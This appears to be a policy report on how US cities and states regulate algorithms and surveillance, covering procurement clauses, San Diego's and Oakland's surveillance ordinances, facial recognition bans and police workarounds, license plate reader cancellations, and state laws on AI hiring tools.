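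Amsterdam wrote standard clauses for buying algorithms before the coalition existed. The clauses distinguish three kinds of information: the choices and data behind the system, the technical details an auditor would need, and an explanation that an affected resident can understand. The vendor can keep the technical details confidential but has to open them to an audit. The city can therefore inspect the system without publishing how it works, which addresses the concern about competitors that US vendors described. The coalition could similarly split the FactSheet into a public summary and a confidential annex with full test results.

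The EU developed its model clauses from Amsterdam's. The version for high-risk systems follows the EU AI Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record keeping and human oversight, and a lighter version covers other systems. Public buyers don't have to use either, but vendors of high-risk systems have similar duties under the Act, so they gain less by refusing the clauses. US cities usually have no such law to back up their contracts.

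The Open Contracting Partnership warns in *Contract clauses*, its guide for public buyers, that unrealistic demands on transparency and accuracy can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail. A right to audit is also of little use to a city that has nobody to carry out the audit.

No one has published a count of the vendors that have accepted the coalition's Vendor Agreement, and no city seems to have announced that it refused or ended a contract because of those terms. Cities have turned vendors down for other reasons. The IT director who turned down the "proprietary" product relied on her own city's policy, and the city that dropped Zoom did so because it disliked a new feature. San José rejected a pilot of ten light poles with cameras and sensors because a privacy review found the security questionable, according to the city's *Privacy in Practice*. These cases show that a city can refuse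 a vendor, but they don't show that standard terms make refusal more likely.

### Can cities change the market together?

Polsky and Doty argue that common terms would give cities leverage they lack individually. Suppose a proper test of a product costs the vendor $100,000, and each city's business brings in $20,000 of profit. The vendor would do better to lose one city's business than to run the test, but if six cities demanded the same test, it would be worth running to keep $120,000 of profit.

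But the six cities have to want the same test. If each demands a different $100,000 test, the vendor will refuse them all, because each customer is worth only $20,000. This matters because most of the cities in the seven-city study planned to "selectively adopt" the coalition's documents, and employees kept the items that felt most important to their city.

The interviews ended in June 2024, three months after the coalition published its first templates, and some cities may have adopted more since. The documents have certainly spread; the DC government's *AI Procurement Handbook*, for example, has sections on an AI FactSheet and on standard AI provisions. But agencies can join the coalition without committing to any of its terms, so the number of members is a poor measure of bargaining power. Most of the FactSheets that Kuehnert and colleagues studied contained no results, though they date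 from as late as October 2025, when the coalition had hundreds of member agencies.

The federal government, a bigger buyer than any city, has also met resistance to its proposed AI terms. GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions* would bar vendors from using government data to train models for other customers. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), a contractors' group, supported the aim of protecting data but called the clause overly broad and warned that it could discourage contractors from using AI.

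Joint buying could still work, but so far cities have shared documents more often than they have made the same demands of vendors. Letting each city choose which terms to adopt would do less damage if they all agreed to keep a few. Good candidates are error rates from a test the city can inspect, a ban on training with city data without permission, and the right to test the product before paying for a full year. Cities could vary the other terms, but they would have to turn down vendors that refuse the shared ones, including some whose products their staff want.

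## Surveillance ordinances in Oakland, Seattle and San Diego

Surveillance ordinances in US cities require a council vote on tools such as drones and license plate readers. Many follow Community Control Over Police Surveillance, a model that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has promoted since 2016.

Police could often get such equipment without asking the council. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)*, police departments have spent hundreds of millions of dollars in federal anti-terrorism grants on surveillance equipment since 2001, usually without public debate. Rubinstein's *Privacy Localism* attributes the rise of local privacy laws partly to the failure of Congress and state legislatures to act.

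The campaign started with bills in 11 cities, according to the ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance Effort Launches with First Wave of Legislation*. In 2021, ACLU lawyer Chad Marlow counted 21 laws covering more than 17 million residents. San Diego passed its law in 2022, which makes at least 22 if no place has repealed one. Nobody seems to publish a current count.

### How an ordinance works

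San Diego's law, the Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Ordinance, has all the usual parts. The version in San Diego City Council's *An Ordinance Amending Chapter 2, Article 10, Division 1* (2024) takes a department through six steps:

1. The department holds at least one public meeting in every council district where it will use the technology.
2. It writes an impact report on the technology's cost, its likely effect on civil liberties, the alternatives, and other governments' experience with it.
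3. It writes a use policy that states who may use the technology and for what, how long the city keeps the data, and who else can see it.
4. The Privacy Advisory Board, a panel of volunteers, has 90 days to support the policy, propose changes, object or take no position.
5. The city council votes. It may approve the technology only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the proposed use will safeguard civil rights, and that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less.
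6. The department reports every year on how it used the technology, who received the data and any violations. The council can then keep, change or rescind the policy.

If the board misses its deadline, the department can go straight to the council. But if the city already uses a technology and the council does not approve it within four meetings of first considering it, the city must stop using it.

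San Diego's departments decide for themselves whether a tool meets the ordinance's definition of surveillance technology, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026). Employers likewise decide whether New York's hiring law covers their tools, but San Diego's ordinance leaves less room for argument because it names examples such as gunshot detectors and license plate readers.

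The council's third finding, on alternatives, is less demanding than it looks, because the department that wants the technology also writes the report explaining why the alternatives are worse. The ordinance doesn't require an independent test of accuracy, and the report must include figures on how well the technology worked elsewhere only if they are available.

### The right to sue

Anyone the city surveils in material violation of San Diego's ordinance can sue for actual damages, with a minimum of $1,000 or $100 per day of violation, whichever is greater. If the police improperly shared a driver's records for 60 days, the driver could recover at least $6,000. License plate readers record every passing car, so many drivers could sue. If 5,000 drivers each won the $1,000 minimum, the city would owe $5 million.

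Other provisions make such a case unlikely. Someone has to discover the violation first, and drivers can't see who searched for their plates. The claimant must then describe the violation to the city, which has 30 days to "cure" it and can use the cure as a defense in court. It isn't clear how a city would cure a data-sharing violation once another agency has copied the data. The court can award the winner at most $15,000 in legal fees, enough for 30 hours of work at $500 an hour.

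The local ACLU sued San Diego over its license plate readers in September 2026 on behalf of the Partnership for the Advancement of New Americans (PANA), a group that works with immigrants and refugees. The suit relies on the right to privacy in California's constitution. *Local ACLU Foundation sues city of San Diego, police department* (2026), a KPBS story on PANA's website, reports that the ACLU is asking the court to end the program, remove the cameras and delete the data. San Diego's ordinance would have been a poor basis for those requests because its section on remedies offers residents only damages and legal fees.

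### Oakland's advisory commission

Oakland's law grew out of a fight over the Domain Awareness Center, which would have combined camera feeds and other data from across the city. After protests in 2014, the council limited the project to the port. It set up a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016 and passed a surveillance ordinance in 2018. Agencies take their impact reports and draft policies to the commission before the council votes.

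The commission helped change how police use the cell-site simulator, a device that imitates a phone tower to locate or identify nearby phones. It worked on a policy that the council adopted in 2017, a year before the ordinance. The policy limits what officers can use the device for and requires a yearly report. A tally of approvals and refusals would count this only as an approval, because police could still use the device.

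The commission can only advise the council, which makes the decision. In December 2025 the council voted 7 to 1 to keep using nearly 300 cameras under a $2.25 million contract with Flock Safety, whose license plate readers feed a searchable database of passing vehicles. But in late August 2026 the city had not signed the contract, according to a local reporter interviewed in Oakland Review of Books' *What’s with Oakland’s Flock contract?* (2026). Until it does, any new protections the city wants in the contract do not bind Flock.

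### What Seattle's definition missed

Seattle's city council passed the city's first surveillance ordinance 9 to 0 in 2013. It required departments to get the council's approval for their rules on operating surveillance equipment. Nearly four years later, the council had approved none and, judging by the public record, no department had submitted any.

In 2017, the Seattle City Council replaced that law with *An Ordinance relating to The City of Seattle's acquisition and use*. It became a model for other cities, but two years later its implementation had also slowed, according to Government Technology's *Seattle Inches Forward on Surveillance Tech Oversight*.

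Seattle's ordinance covers technology designed or mainly intended to observe or analyze the movements, behavior or actions of identifiable people in a way likely to raise concerns about civil liberties or racial equity. That clearly includes license plate readers, but probably not a welfare fraud model like Amsterdam's Smart Check, even though such a model could harm an applicant more than a camera would. The model mostly uses records that people gave the city when they applied for benefits, and few officials would say its purpose was surveillance.

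Young, Katell and Krafft (2019), in *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability*, studied Seattle's ordinance and surveyed efforts in five other cities. They point out that many surveillance technologies have algorithmic components, so these laws already regulate some algorithms. But they found that a gap in the laws' definitions could hinder later attempts to regulate algorithms. They recommend that laws distinguish more finely between types of analytic and information systems, and that cities include risk assessment in the review.

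The first recommendation matters because a council might accept a camera that helps police find a stolen car but object to software that searches the same images for patterns in where people go. If the law treats the camera and the software as one technology, the council may approve the software without noticing. San Diego later exempted much of that software from review.

### San Diego's backlog

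San Diego adopted its ordinance in response to streetlights with cameras. In 2016 the city agreed to spend $30 million on lights with sensors that would track traffic and parking. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a reposted San Diego Union-Tribune article, reports that the police took well over a year to realize that the 3,000 lights contained cameras. Officers began using the footage in investigations in 2018. Residents protested when they found out, and the mayor had the system shut off in 2020.

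San Diego's council passed the TRUST Ordinance in August 2022 and gave departments one year to get their existing technology approved. Departments identified about 300 items. The city calculated that holding a meeting on each item in all nine council districts would require about 2,700 meetings. In July 2023 the board's chair said that none of the items had completed the review, StateScoop reported. That month the council voted unanimously to extend the deadline to September 2026, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council extends deadline for approval of city's surveillance technology* (2023).

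The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024) reported that only one technology, a police network of cameras and license plate readers, had been through the whole process, which took eight months. The city blamed the law's wording for the continued slow progress, while some advocates blamed the city, which had not produced a definitive list of its technologies or filled a long-vacant seat on the board.

Both had a point. The list of 300 included Google Maps and software for sending email newsletters, which don't need nine public meetings. But KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024) reported that most departments were far behind the police, and that a city spokesperson did not explain why. Even with an unclear definition of surveillance, a department could start with its drones.

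### The 2024 amendments

In January 2024 the council voted 6 to 2 to narrow the law. The council exempted ordinary business software, which was sensible, but it also exempted fixed security cameras on city property and databases that the police share with other agencies. City employees assigned to federal task forces no longer have to follow the review process for that work, according to Courthouse News. The mayor's office also wanted to cut the board's review period from 90 days to 60, but the council refused.

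Councilmember Raul Campillo added an exemption for police software that analyzes data from any technology the council has approved or exempted. Council President Sean Elo-Rivera objected to "software that supercharges the technology that has been approved". I think most readers of Young and colleagues would agree with him.

The ordinance still lists crime-forecasting software as surveillance technology, but the police could now argue that a forecasting tool is exempt if it runs on license plate data.

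The amendments probably removed more technologies from the backlog than the reviews did. The police brought 54 technologies to the council in 2025. In July 2026, two months before the deadline, 24 more in about 11 other departments still needed review, according to the San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *Minutes of Meeting* (2026). Besides these 78, other departments had already taken a few through the process, but most of the original 300 seem to have been removed from the list without a review.

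In July, Bultman (2026) reported in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF* that San Francisco's Board of Supervisors would also consider reducing oversight of surveillance technology, through a provision in a large bill.

### How San Diego approved and then dropped its license plate readers

In November 2025, San Diego's Privacy Advisory Board advised the city council to stop the use of license plate readers until the police corrected their annual report. The board's *PAB Review and Recommendation* (2025) stated that neither the police nor Flock was complying with the ordinance. The police had already revised the report once. According to the police department's *Revised Annual Report* (2025), the first version mistakenly left out a period when other California police agencies could access the data.

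The council approved the readers anyway in December by 5 votes to 3. It approved a new set of streetlight cameras by 6 to 2 and the other 52 police technologies unanimously, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council allows use of license plate reader technology* (2025). Hundreds of people spoke at the meeting, most of them against the approvals.

Eleven months later, on November 16, 2026, the council reversed itself and voted 7 to 0, with two members absent, to end the use of the readers. It also voted 5 to 2 to withdraw its approval of the streetlight cameras, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026). Police officers lost access to the system by noon the next day, except for two administrators who were closing it down.

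Councilmember Stephen Whitburn had withdrawn his support in October, saying residents feared the cameras were helping the federal immigration crackdown. Campillo had withdrawn his in November, after news reports that police had allegedly used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a reposted KPBS story, reports that the council president then moved the yearly review forward from December.

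The ordinance helped by giving the council a scheduled vote on whether to continue. But the alleged misuse became public through the press, apparently not through the ordinance's reporting rules. The ordinance may not have covered that search, because it exempts technology the city uses to investigate its own employees, though the exemption doesn't mention civilians. The police had tightened their own rules only weeks earlier. Hargrove and Balc (2026) reported in *San Diego police will no longer use "other" as reason for searching* that officers would have to give a more specific reason for each search.

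San Diego also shut down its first streetlight cameras in 2020, before it had an ordinance. Public anger was enough to bring about the shutdown both times. The main difference in 2026 was that the council could formally withdraw approval without waiting for the mayor to act.

### New York's disclosure law

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, passed in 2020, gives the council no such vote. The police must publish an impact and use policy for each surveillance technology, normally 90 days before they start to use it, and accept public comments. They can then use the technology even if the comments oppose it. The council could ban a technology only by passing a new law.

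The inspector general for the police, part of the city's Department of Investigation, checks compliance. Its first assessment, in November 2022, found that the police had largely published what the act required. But the policies relied on general language, and some covered several technologies at once, which made it hard to tell how the police were using each one.

A council that has to approve a policy can send back a vague one, whereas under the POST Act the police can publish a vague policy and keep using the technology. San Diego's experience suggests that a council vote doesn't guarantee accurate reports either, but the city's board could at least ask the council to stop the program until the police corrected their reports.

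### What does near-universal approval mean?

No systematic count of approvals, refusals and late reports across cities seems to exist. DeGroff and Cahn (2021), in *New CCOPS on the Beat*, made an early assessment and thought the laws appeared to be giving the public more insight and cities more control. Most of the laws were then only a few years old. The available votes look like this:

| Decision | Result |
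|---|---|
| Seattle council on police technologies, reported in March 2023 | Approved unanimously |
| San Diego council on 54 police technologies, December 2025 | Approved all 54, 52 of them unanimously |
| Oakland council on Flock cameras, December 2025 | Approved, 7 to 1 |
| San Diego council on license plate readers and streetlight cameras, November 2026 | Withdrew approval of both |

The process can be read as a formality. San Diego's council approved the license plate readers five weeks after its own board advised against them. Seattle residents complained that the city had ignored their concerns (Oron, 2023, *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies*). Most of the San Diego votes also concerned equipment the police already had, so a refusal would have wasted money the city had spent and taken away equipment officers relied on.

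Alternatively, agencies may drop or amend weak proposals before anyone votes. Oakland's policy on cell-site simulators, for example, was amended before the vote. San Diego's second streetlight system had 500 cameras, down from 3,000 in the first, and came with a written policy, although cost or technology may explain the smaller number.

We can't tell from an approval rate which of these readings is right. Suppose the police in one city consider 100 technologies, drop 30 because they expect the council to object, and submit 70. The police in another city submit all 100. If both councils approve everything submitted, both rates are 100 percent, but the first city's ordinance has kept 30 technologies out of use.

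Unanimous votes are also weak evidence, because many of San Diego's 52 uncontested items may have deserved approval. The case of the license plate readers is more useful because the board had identified specific violations. The council treated the board's advice as optional in that case, which supports the first reading.

San Diego's records could help settle the question. In 2023 the police released reports on more than 70 technologies, but the council voted on only 54 in 2025. The police may have given up some of the others because of the review or merged them into a single policy, or the 2024 amendments may have exempted them. Researchers could trace each missing technology to find out what happened to it.

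New technology would be a better test, because an agency can abandon a purchase more easily than equipment it uses every day. San Diego's departments have to notify the board before they ask vendors for proposals. Researchers could compare those notices with the council's votes to find plans that departments withdrew. They could also compare the first draft of each policy with the final one to see whether the review shortened data retention or limited access. They would still miss plans that a department dropped before it notified the board. To find those, they could use contracts and grant applications to compare purchases in similar cities with and without an ordinance.

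## Facial recognition bans and police access through outside parties

In 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The ban is part of the city's surveillance ordinance, but the police can't get an exemption through the usual approval process. Facial recognition software suggests possible matches for a photo, and an officer decides whether any of them is the right person.

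A facial recognition ban can stop police from acquiring the software, using it, or using results from someone else's software. San Francisco's ban covers all three. Under the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 286-19* (2019), which amended the ban within its first year, departments may not "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or information obtained from it. A department that receives an unrequested match doesn't break the law if it logs the match in its annual report.

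The amendment also let departments keep devices with built-in facial recognition that they can't remove, as long as nobody uses that feature. It gave the city 30 days to correct a violation before anyone could sue.

### What the wording leaves open

The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans. In six of the cities, the ban's wording or officials' interpretation of it let police use facial recognition results from outside parties. The table includes four of those six bans and three stricter rules.

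| City | What the rule covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | The city's own use, with an exemption for technology that another government body runs | Results from state and other police databases |
| Madison, Wisconsin | Similar to Pittsburgh | Results from businesses too, according to the police |
| Easthampton, Massachusetts | Use by the city | Results from other police forces but not from businesses, according to the police |
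| Northampton, Massachusetts | Any use of city resources, including staff time | Results from both, according to the police chief; nothing, according to an ACLU lawyer |
| Berkeley, California | Requesting results as well as using them | Evidence about a specific crime that nobody intentionally solicited |
| Austin, Texas | The technology and "information obtained" from it | Emergencies, with the city manager's approval |
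| Portland, Oregon | The police, and businesses in places open to the public | Uses needed to comply with other laws |

The Berkeley entry describes the text a committee recommended to the Berkeley City Council (2019). Pittsburgh council member Ricky Burgess voted for his city's ban but told colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition."

An exemption for unsolicited results is reasonable because police can't control what other agencies send them, but it is easy to exploit. An officer can send nearby agencies a flier with a suspect's photo without mentioning facial recognition. The regional intelligence center for Northern California told The Markup that it runs a facial recognition search whenever it gets an identification request. In 2020, it sent San Francisco police a match for a man they suspected of firing a gun. The police said officers had already recognized him.

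### How many bans are left?

About 18 cities had facial recognition bans by the end of 2020. Five more followed in 2021 and none in the next two years, according to Biometric Update's *US cities weigh value of facial recognition for police*. In May 2024 the Security Industry Association, a trade group, counted bans in 21 cities or counties and the state of Vermont. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since, so about 20 local bans is the best available estimate.

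Several governments loosened or ended their bans as crime rose. Virginia ended its ban on local police use in July 2022, a year after approving it, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Cities Are Backing Off Banning Facial Recognition as Crime Rises* (2022). New Orleans replaced its ban with permission for limited use the same year. Vermont had already added an exception for investigating child sex crimes, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises*. San Francisco kept its ban when a 2024 ballot measure let the police use other new surveillance technology for a year before seeking approval.

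### Asking the police next door

In an investigation for the Washington Post, MacMillan (2024) found that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighboring forces to run searches for them.

San Francisco's police had disclosed five such requests themselves, in the annual surveillance technology report they must give the Board of Supervisors. In 2020 and 2021, officers asked a regional intelligence center and the police in Daly City to identify suspects in robberies, stabbings and an assault. None of the searches produced a match. A police spokesman said the requests were unauthorized and violated the ordinance, but would not say whether the department had disciplined anyone. The city did not penalize the department.

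Public records requests and confidential sources showed that Austin police got facial recognition results from police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away. Leander used Clearview AI, which searches billions of images taken from social media and other websites. Between May 2022 and January 2024, Austin officers emailed Leander at least six times to ask for a search. Leander sent results in at least seven other cases, though it wasn't clear that anyone had explicitly asked. One detective wrote that the robbery unit had referred him, so other officers knew about the arrangement. Austin's police department said it had never authorized the searches and began a review.

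Both cities had banned the use of facial recognition results, so better wording would not have prevented these searches. San Francisco's amended text refers to facial recognition on "City-issued" software or devices, which might seem to exempt a neighboring agency's software, but the police did not argue this. The officers needed only to send an email, so there was no purchase for a council or finance office to notice.

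The bans may still have worked fairly well. According to Biometric Update, Miami's police ran 2,500 searches in four years, or more than 600 a year. Even if Austin's true number were ten times the 13 that MacMillan documented, it would be far lower than Miami's.

Police in Milwaukee, which had no ban, also used other agencies' facial recognition licenses. In April 2025 they acknowledged having done so for two to three years without a written policy, according to Milwaukee NNS, a local news service. They were then considering a deal with the company Biometrica, and residents' opposition to the deal was strong. In February 2026 the police chief prohibited all use of the technology until the department had a policy. The department's announcement, quoted in *The correct call* (Brower, 2026), describes the moratorium as voluntary, so the police could presumably lift it without a council vote.

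### Live alerts in New Orleans

New Orleans's 2022 ordinance let police use facial recognition to find specific suspects in violent crimes, but not to track people in public. Officers had to send a still image to a state center in Baton Rouge, where two trained examiners had to agree on a match. The police also had to report their searches to the city council.

From early 2023, officers received matches from another source, Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde. The group had more than 200 cameras that scanned passersby for people on a watch list. When the software found a possible match, it sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. The city had no contract with the group and paid it nothing. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed the arrangement, using police reports, court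 records, internal emails and Project NOLA's own Facebook posts.

Police officers often asked Lagarde for help, so they weren't just receiving alerts the way they might receive a tip from a neighbor looking out of her window, as the district attorney, Jason Williams, put it. In one case, a detective gave Lagarde images of a man who had snatched a phone. Project NOLA suggested a name, police got a warrant, and Lagarde added the man to the watch list. A few days later the camera system matched his face and alerted the police. A police sergeant said the detective had asked only for videos. The police report didn't mention facial recognition, and the department didn't include any of the Project NOLA cases in its reports to the council.

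Unlike a neighbor, Project NOLA also compared everyone who walked past its cameras with a list of suspects. Suppose the cameras scan 50,000 people in a day and wrongly flag one in 10,000, producing five false alerts. If they also correctly flag one wanted person, five of the six alerts will be wrong. The ordinance required two examiners partly to catch such mistakes, but Project NOLA's alerts went straight to officers.

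The Post began requesting records in February 2025. In early April, after a police captain flagged the alerts as a potential problem, Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused them and began a review of how officers had used them. The results do not seem to be public. Lagarde said that even with the app alerts paused, his staff still used phone, text and email to tell police where wanted people were.

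Two council members then proposed allowing wider use of facial recognition. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that one of them withdrew the ordinance in August 2025 and that Project NOLA was still sending matches to the state police and federal agencies. A year later, the city decided not to apply for a federal grant that would have paid for high-tech policing in return for help with deportations (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”*). That decision kept out one new source of surveillance equipment but didn't affect the existing cameras, which the city doesn't own.

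### License plate readers and shared data

License plate reader data mostly flows the other way, from the city that pays for the cameras to outside agencies that search the records. If departments share data, an officer in one city can look up where a car has been in another city.

A city's policy binds only its own officers. If a city shares its data with 200 departments, and 50 officers in each can search it, then 10,000 outside officers have access to the records and the city can't discipline any of them. The city council of Hutto, Texas, gave roughly this reason when it stopped using Flock's license plate readers in September 2026.

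No single discovery seems to have started the backlash. *The Number Of Cities That Have Dropped Flock Camera Contracts* (Chemello, 2026) credits investigations by authorities and the media with revealing who was using the data. A database from the Institute for Justice (2026), a legal advocacy group, lists 284 local governments that cancelled or did not renew plate reader contracts between January 2025 and October 22, 2026. The group is suing over the cameras in two cities, so a high number helps its case, and its list includes the city of Newburgh, New York, twice. But the list leaves out governments that only paused their cameras or switched vendors. Contracts kept ending after that date. Renton, Washington, ended its contract with Flock on November 2, according to KIRO 7's *City of Renton ends Flock camera contract* (2026). Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License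 Plate Reader Contract* (2026) reports that in December the council president of Columbus, Ohio, announced that the city would not renew, citing broken public trust and privacy concerns.

Many of the governments on the list cited residents' privacy concerns, but others had different reasons. Chesterton, Indiana, ended its program after appointing a special prosecutor to investigate a former police corporal for possible misuse of the data. Cumberland, Rhode Island, did so after a lawsuit over a false arrest. Itasca County, Minnesota, called its cameras "easy money to cut". The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, said the readers had become less useful because other governments had stopped using them; if so, each cancellation makes others slightly more likely.

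El Paso shut down its 150 cameras and barred officials from installing more without the council's approval. Albany, California, let its Flock contract expire and rejected a replacement from Motorola, partly over fears about immigration enforcement, according to *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026).

Cancelling a contract does not always end the surveillance. Plymouth cancelled its contract with Flock after the cameras wrongly flagged a journalist. The journalist reports that the police chief had to unplug the cameras because Flock had not removed them (Feder (2026), in *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*). The city of Newburgh voted to give up its license plate readers, but the neighboring town of Newburgh still has its own. City police could ask the town to look up a plate, much as Austin asked Leander to look up a face.

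Police can also get surveillance data and tools from other sources. *Flock is catching flak* (Anderson, 2026) describes software for police control rooms that combines data from many systems, which some experts find more worrying than Flock. The Department of Homeland Security plans to give local police facial recognition technology, according to *DHS document shares plan to give local police department's facial recognition tech* (Anderson and Martínez, 2026). A city that bans only buying the technology might not be able to stop its police from accepting it.

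### Crimes solved and wrongful arrests

Police argue that cities should regulate these tools instead of giving them up. Prosecutors in Milwaukee County describe a 2021 home invasion and sexual assault case in which another agency's software produced about five possible suspects from surveillance footage. Investigators settled on one after finding other evidence, including an identification by his former spouse, and prosecutors gave the defense all the names. In New Orleans, Kirkpatrick said the technology helped identify one of ten inmates who escaped from jail in May 2025.

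Strict controls can also make facial recognition nearly useless to police. New Orleans's required procedure had contributed to one arrest since October 2022, and investigators complained that it was slow. Project NOLA claims at least 34 arrests since early 2023, but nobody can verify that number or tell how many people its cameras misidentified. Violent crime fell in much of the country, including places without such cameras, which weakens supporters' claim that the cameras reduced crime.

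By May 2025, the Post had counted at least eight Americans wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Six of the first seven were Black, and a 2019 federal study found the software less accurate for people of color. Some police had made arrests without independent evidence.

The eight known wrongful arrests are few compared with the number of searches, since Miami alone ran 2,500. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, though, because police often leave facial recognition out of their reports. The ACLU of Wisconsin checked 16 cases that Milwaukee's police had chosen to show the technology's usefulness, and several of the police reports did not mention it, according to Route Fifty's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026).

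More accurate software would not satisfy everyone. London's police say their live facial recognition has never led to a false arrest, but the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch objects that it treats every passerby as a potential suspect. That objection applies much more to cameras that scan a whole street than to a search for one person's face, so a city can reasonably ban live scanning and allow individual searches under strict rules.

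### Rules on use and on evidence

A rule against owning a tool fails when police can get its output as a service, and much AI software is now provided that way. A city can ban police from obtaining the output as well, but Austin did so and its officers still got it, so a city also needs a way to detect violations.

A city could require officers to log every match they request or receive, whoever ran the search, and give the log to prosecutors. Someone outside the police would have to look for missing entries. Searching all police email for "facial recognition" is not practical, since Milwaukee's IT department found the phrase in 196,688 emails from 2020 to 2025. An auditor could start with messages to agencies known to have the software. In Austin, checking the emails exchanged with Leander would probably have been enough. A city could also share plate reader data only with agencies that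 accept its limits in writing, and cut off any that break them.

Courts could also refuse to admit evidence that police obtained in violation of a ban. Three localities have included such a remedy in their surveillance laws, according to the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. The risk of losing evidence gives police a strong reason to comply. When Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in New Orleans, she wrote that she did not want to "lose any cases of violent criminals based on policy violations".

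To have much effect, a rule that excludes facial recognition matches from court would also have to exclude evidence that police found because of a match. Police treat a match as a lead, and prosecutors seldom present it in court. It isn't clear that state courts would follow a city's rule on this, and the rule wouldn't help someone whom police stopped but never charged.

Ann Arbor, Michigan, considered a weaker restriction, which would stop prosecutors from using facial recognition as the sole or primary evidence. Police could too easily get around this by having a witness identify the software's match in a lineup. The software picks people who look like the suspect, so a witness who sees the wrong man in a lineup may well pick him too.

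These evidence rules don't help defendants who don't know that police used facial recognition, and courts disagree about whether prosecutors have to tell them. In Wisconsin, public defenders learn to look for vague phrases in police reports, such as "investigative lead", that may mean an officer used it. Cities that want evidence rules should therefore start by making police disclose every match.

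## Which city rules other governments copied, changed or overrode

At least five US states have made rules for AI in hiring since New York City began enforcing its audit law in July 2023. These rules rely on notices, record-keeping or liability for discrimination, and none of the five states requires employers to publish a bias audit. Colorado repealed a stricter law before it took effect.

### Hiring rules in five states

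| Government | Main duty on employers that use hiring software | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Publish a yearly independent bias audit and notify candidates | Enforceable since July 2023 |
| Illinois | Avoid discriminatory effects and give notice | In force since January 2026, with detailed rules on notice postponed |
| California | Avoid discrimination and keep data from automated systems for four years | In force since October 2025 |
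| New Jersey | Avoid a disparate impact that the employer cannot justify | In force since December 2025 |
| Colorado | Give notice, keep records and, in some cases, offer human review of a rejection | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Connecticut | Give notice that names the tool and the data it analyzes | Starts October 1, 2027 |

Illinois, California and New Jersey make employers liable for discriminatory results, while New York City's audit law leaves that liability to other statutes. Illinois also forbids employers to use zip codes as a substitute for race or another protected characteristic, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). But someone still has to discover the discrimination, and a rejected applicant in Chicago can't see how the software scored other applicants because the employer doesn't have to publish any figures.

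New York's hiring law doesn't require employers to keep such records for DCWP to inspect, while an investigator in California can ask for four years of data. In July 2026, California's legislators were also considering new testing and transparency requirements, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

A 2022 bill in New Jersey's legislature would have required yearly bias audits of hiring tools, similar to New York City's law, but it did not pass. The state's civil rights agency instead adopted general rules on disparate impact that also apply to hiring software.

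Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further than New York's law. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care, and it required annual impact assessments. The state delayed the start date from February to June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, then replaced the law in May 2026. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that the new law drops both requirements. No company had to complete an assessment under the 2024 act, so nobody can compare those assessments with New York's audits.

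*Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from industry and the federal government. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many technology companies had warned that the old law would drive business out of the state. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new law exempts many of the industries likely to use such software and gives residents no right to sue.

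The penalties could still be much higher than New York's. Colorado's attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, can seek up to $20,000 per violation. If each applicant counted as a separate violation, failing to notify 50 people could cost an employer $1 million. In New York the same failure would cost at most $74,000.

### Did the states learn from New York?

Connecticut's law, Senate Bill 5, is the closest descendant of New York's. Washington Legal Foundation describes its framework as derived from laws such as New York's, and it uses the same term, automated employment decision tool. It also changes several things that went badly in New York:

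- It covers a tool whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision. An employer that gives a score and an interview 40 percent of the weight each would probably be covered, whereas in New York it is exempt.
- The notice must give the tool's trade name, which a notice in New York can leave out.
- Courts and the state's human rights commission may consider evidence of anti-bias testing. This gives employers a reason to test, because a careful test could help them defend a case.

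Connecticut dropped the published audit, however. The legislature also removed a requirement in an earlier version of the bill that employers explain the core reasons for an adverse decision. Connecticut applicants will know more than those in New York about which tool screened them, but they will have no figures on how it treats different groups.

These changes look like lessons from New York, but they also suit employers, since a notice costs less than an audit. The dates limit how much the other states could have learned. Illinois and Colorado passed their first laws in 2024, when the Cornell search was the main evidence on compliance. California's rules took effect two months before the State Comptroller criticized New York's enforcement. Only Connecticut's law and Colorado's replacement clearly came after that criticism, and it is uncertain whether lawmakers in either state relied on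 New York's results. A committee report that discussed the 18 audits or the two complaints would be much better evidence of New York's influence than a shared definition.

The states could have kept the audit but required employers to file the results confidentially with a civil rights agency. Employers would have less reason to fear handing evidence to private plaintiffs, and the agency could investigate employers with the worst ratios. Applicants would lose the published figures, but few employers in New York publish them.

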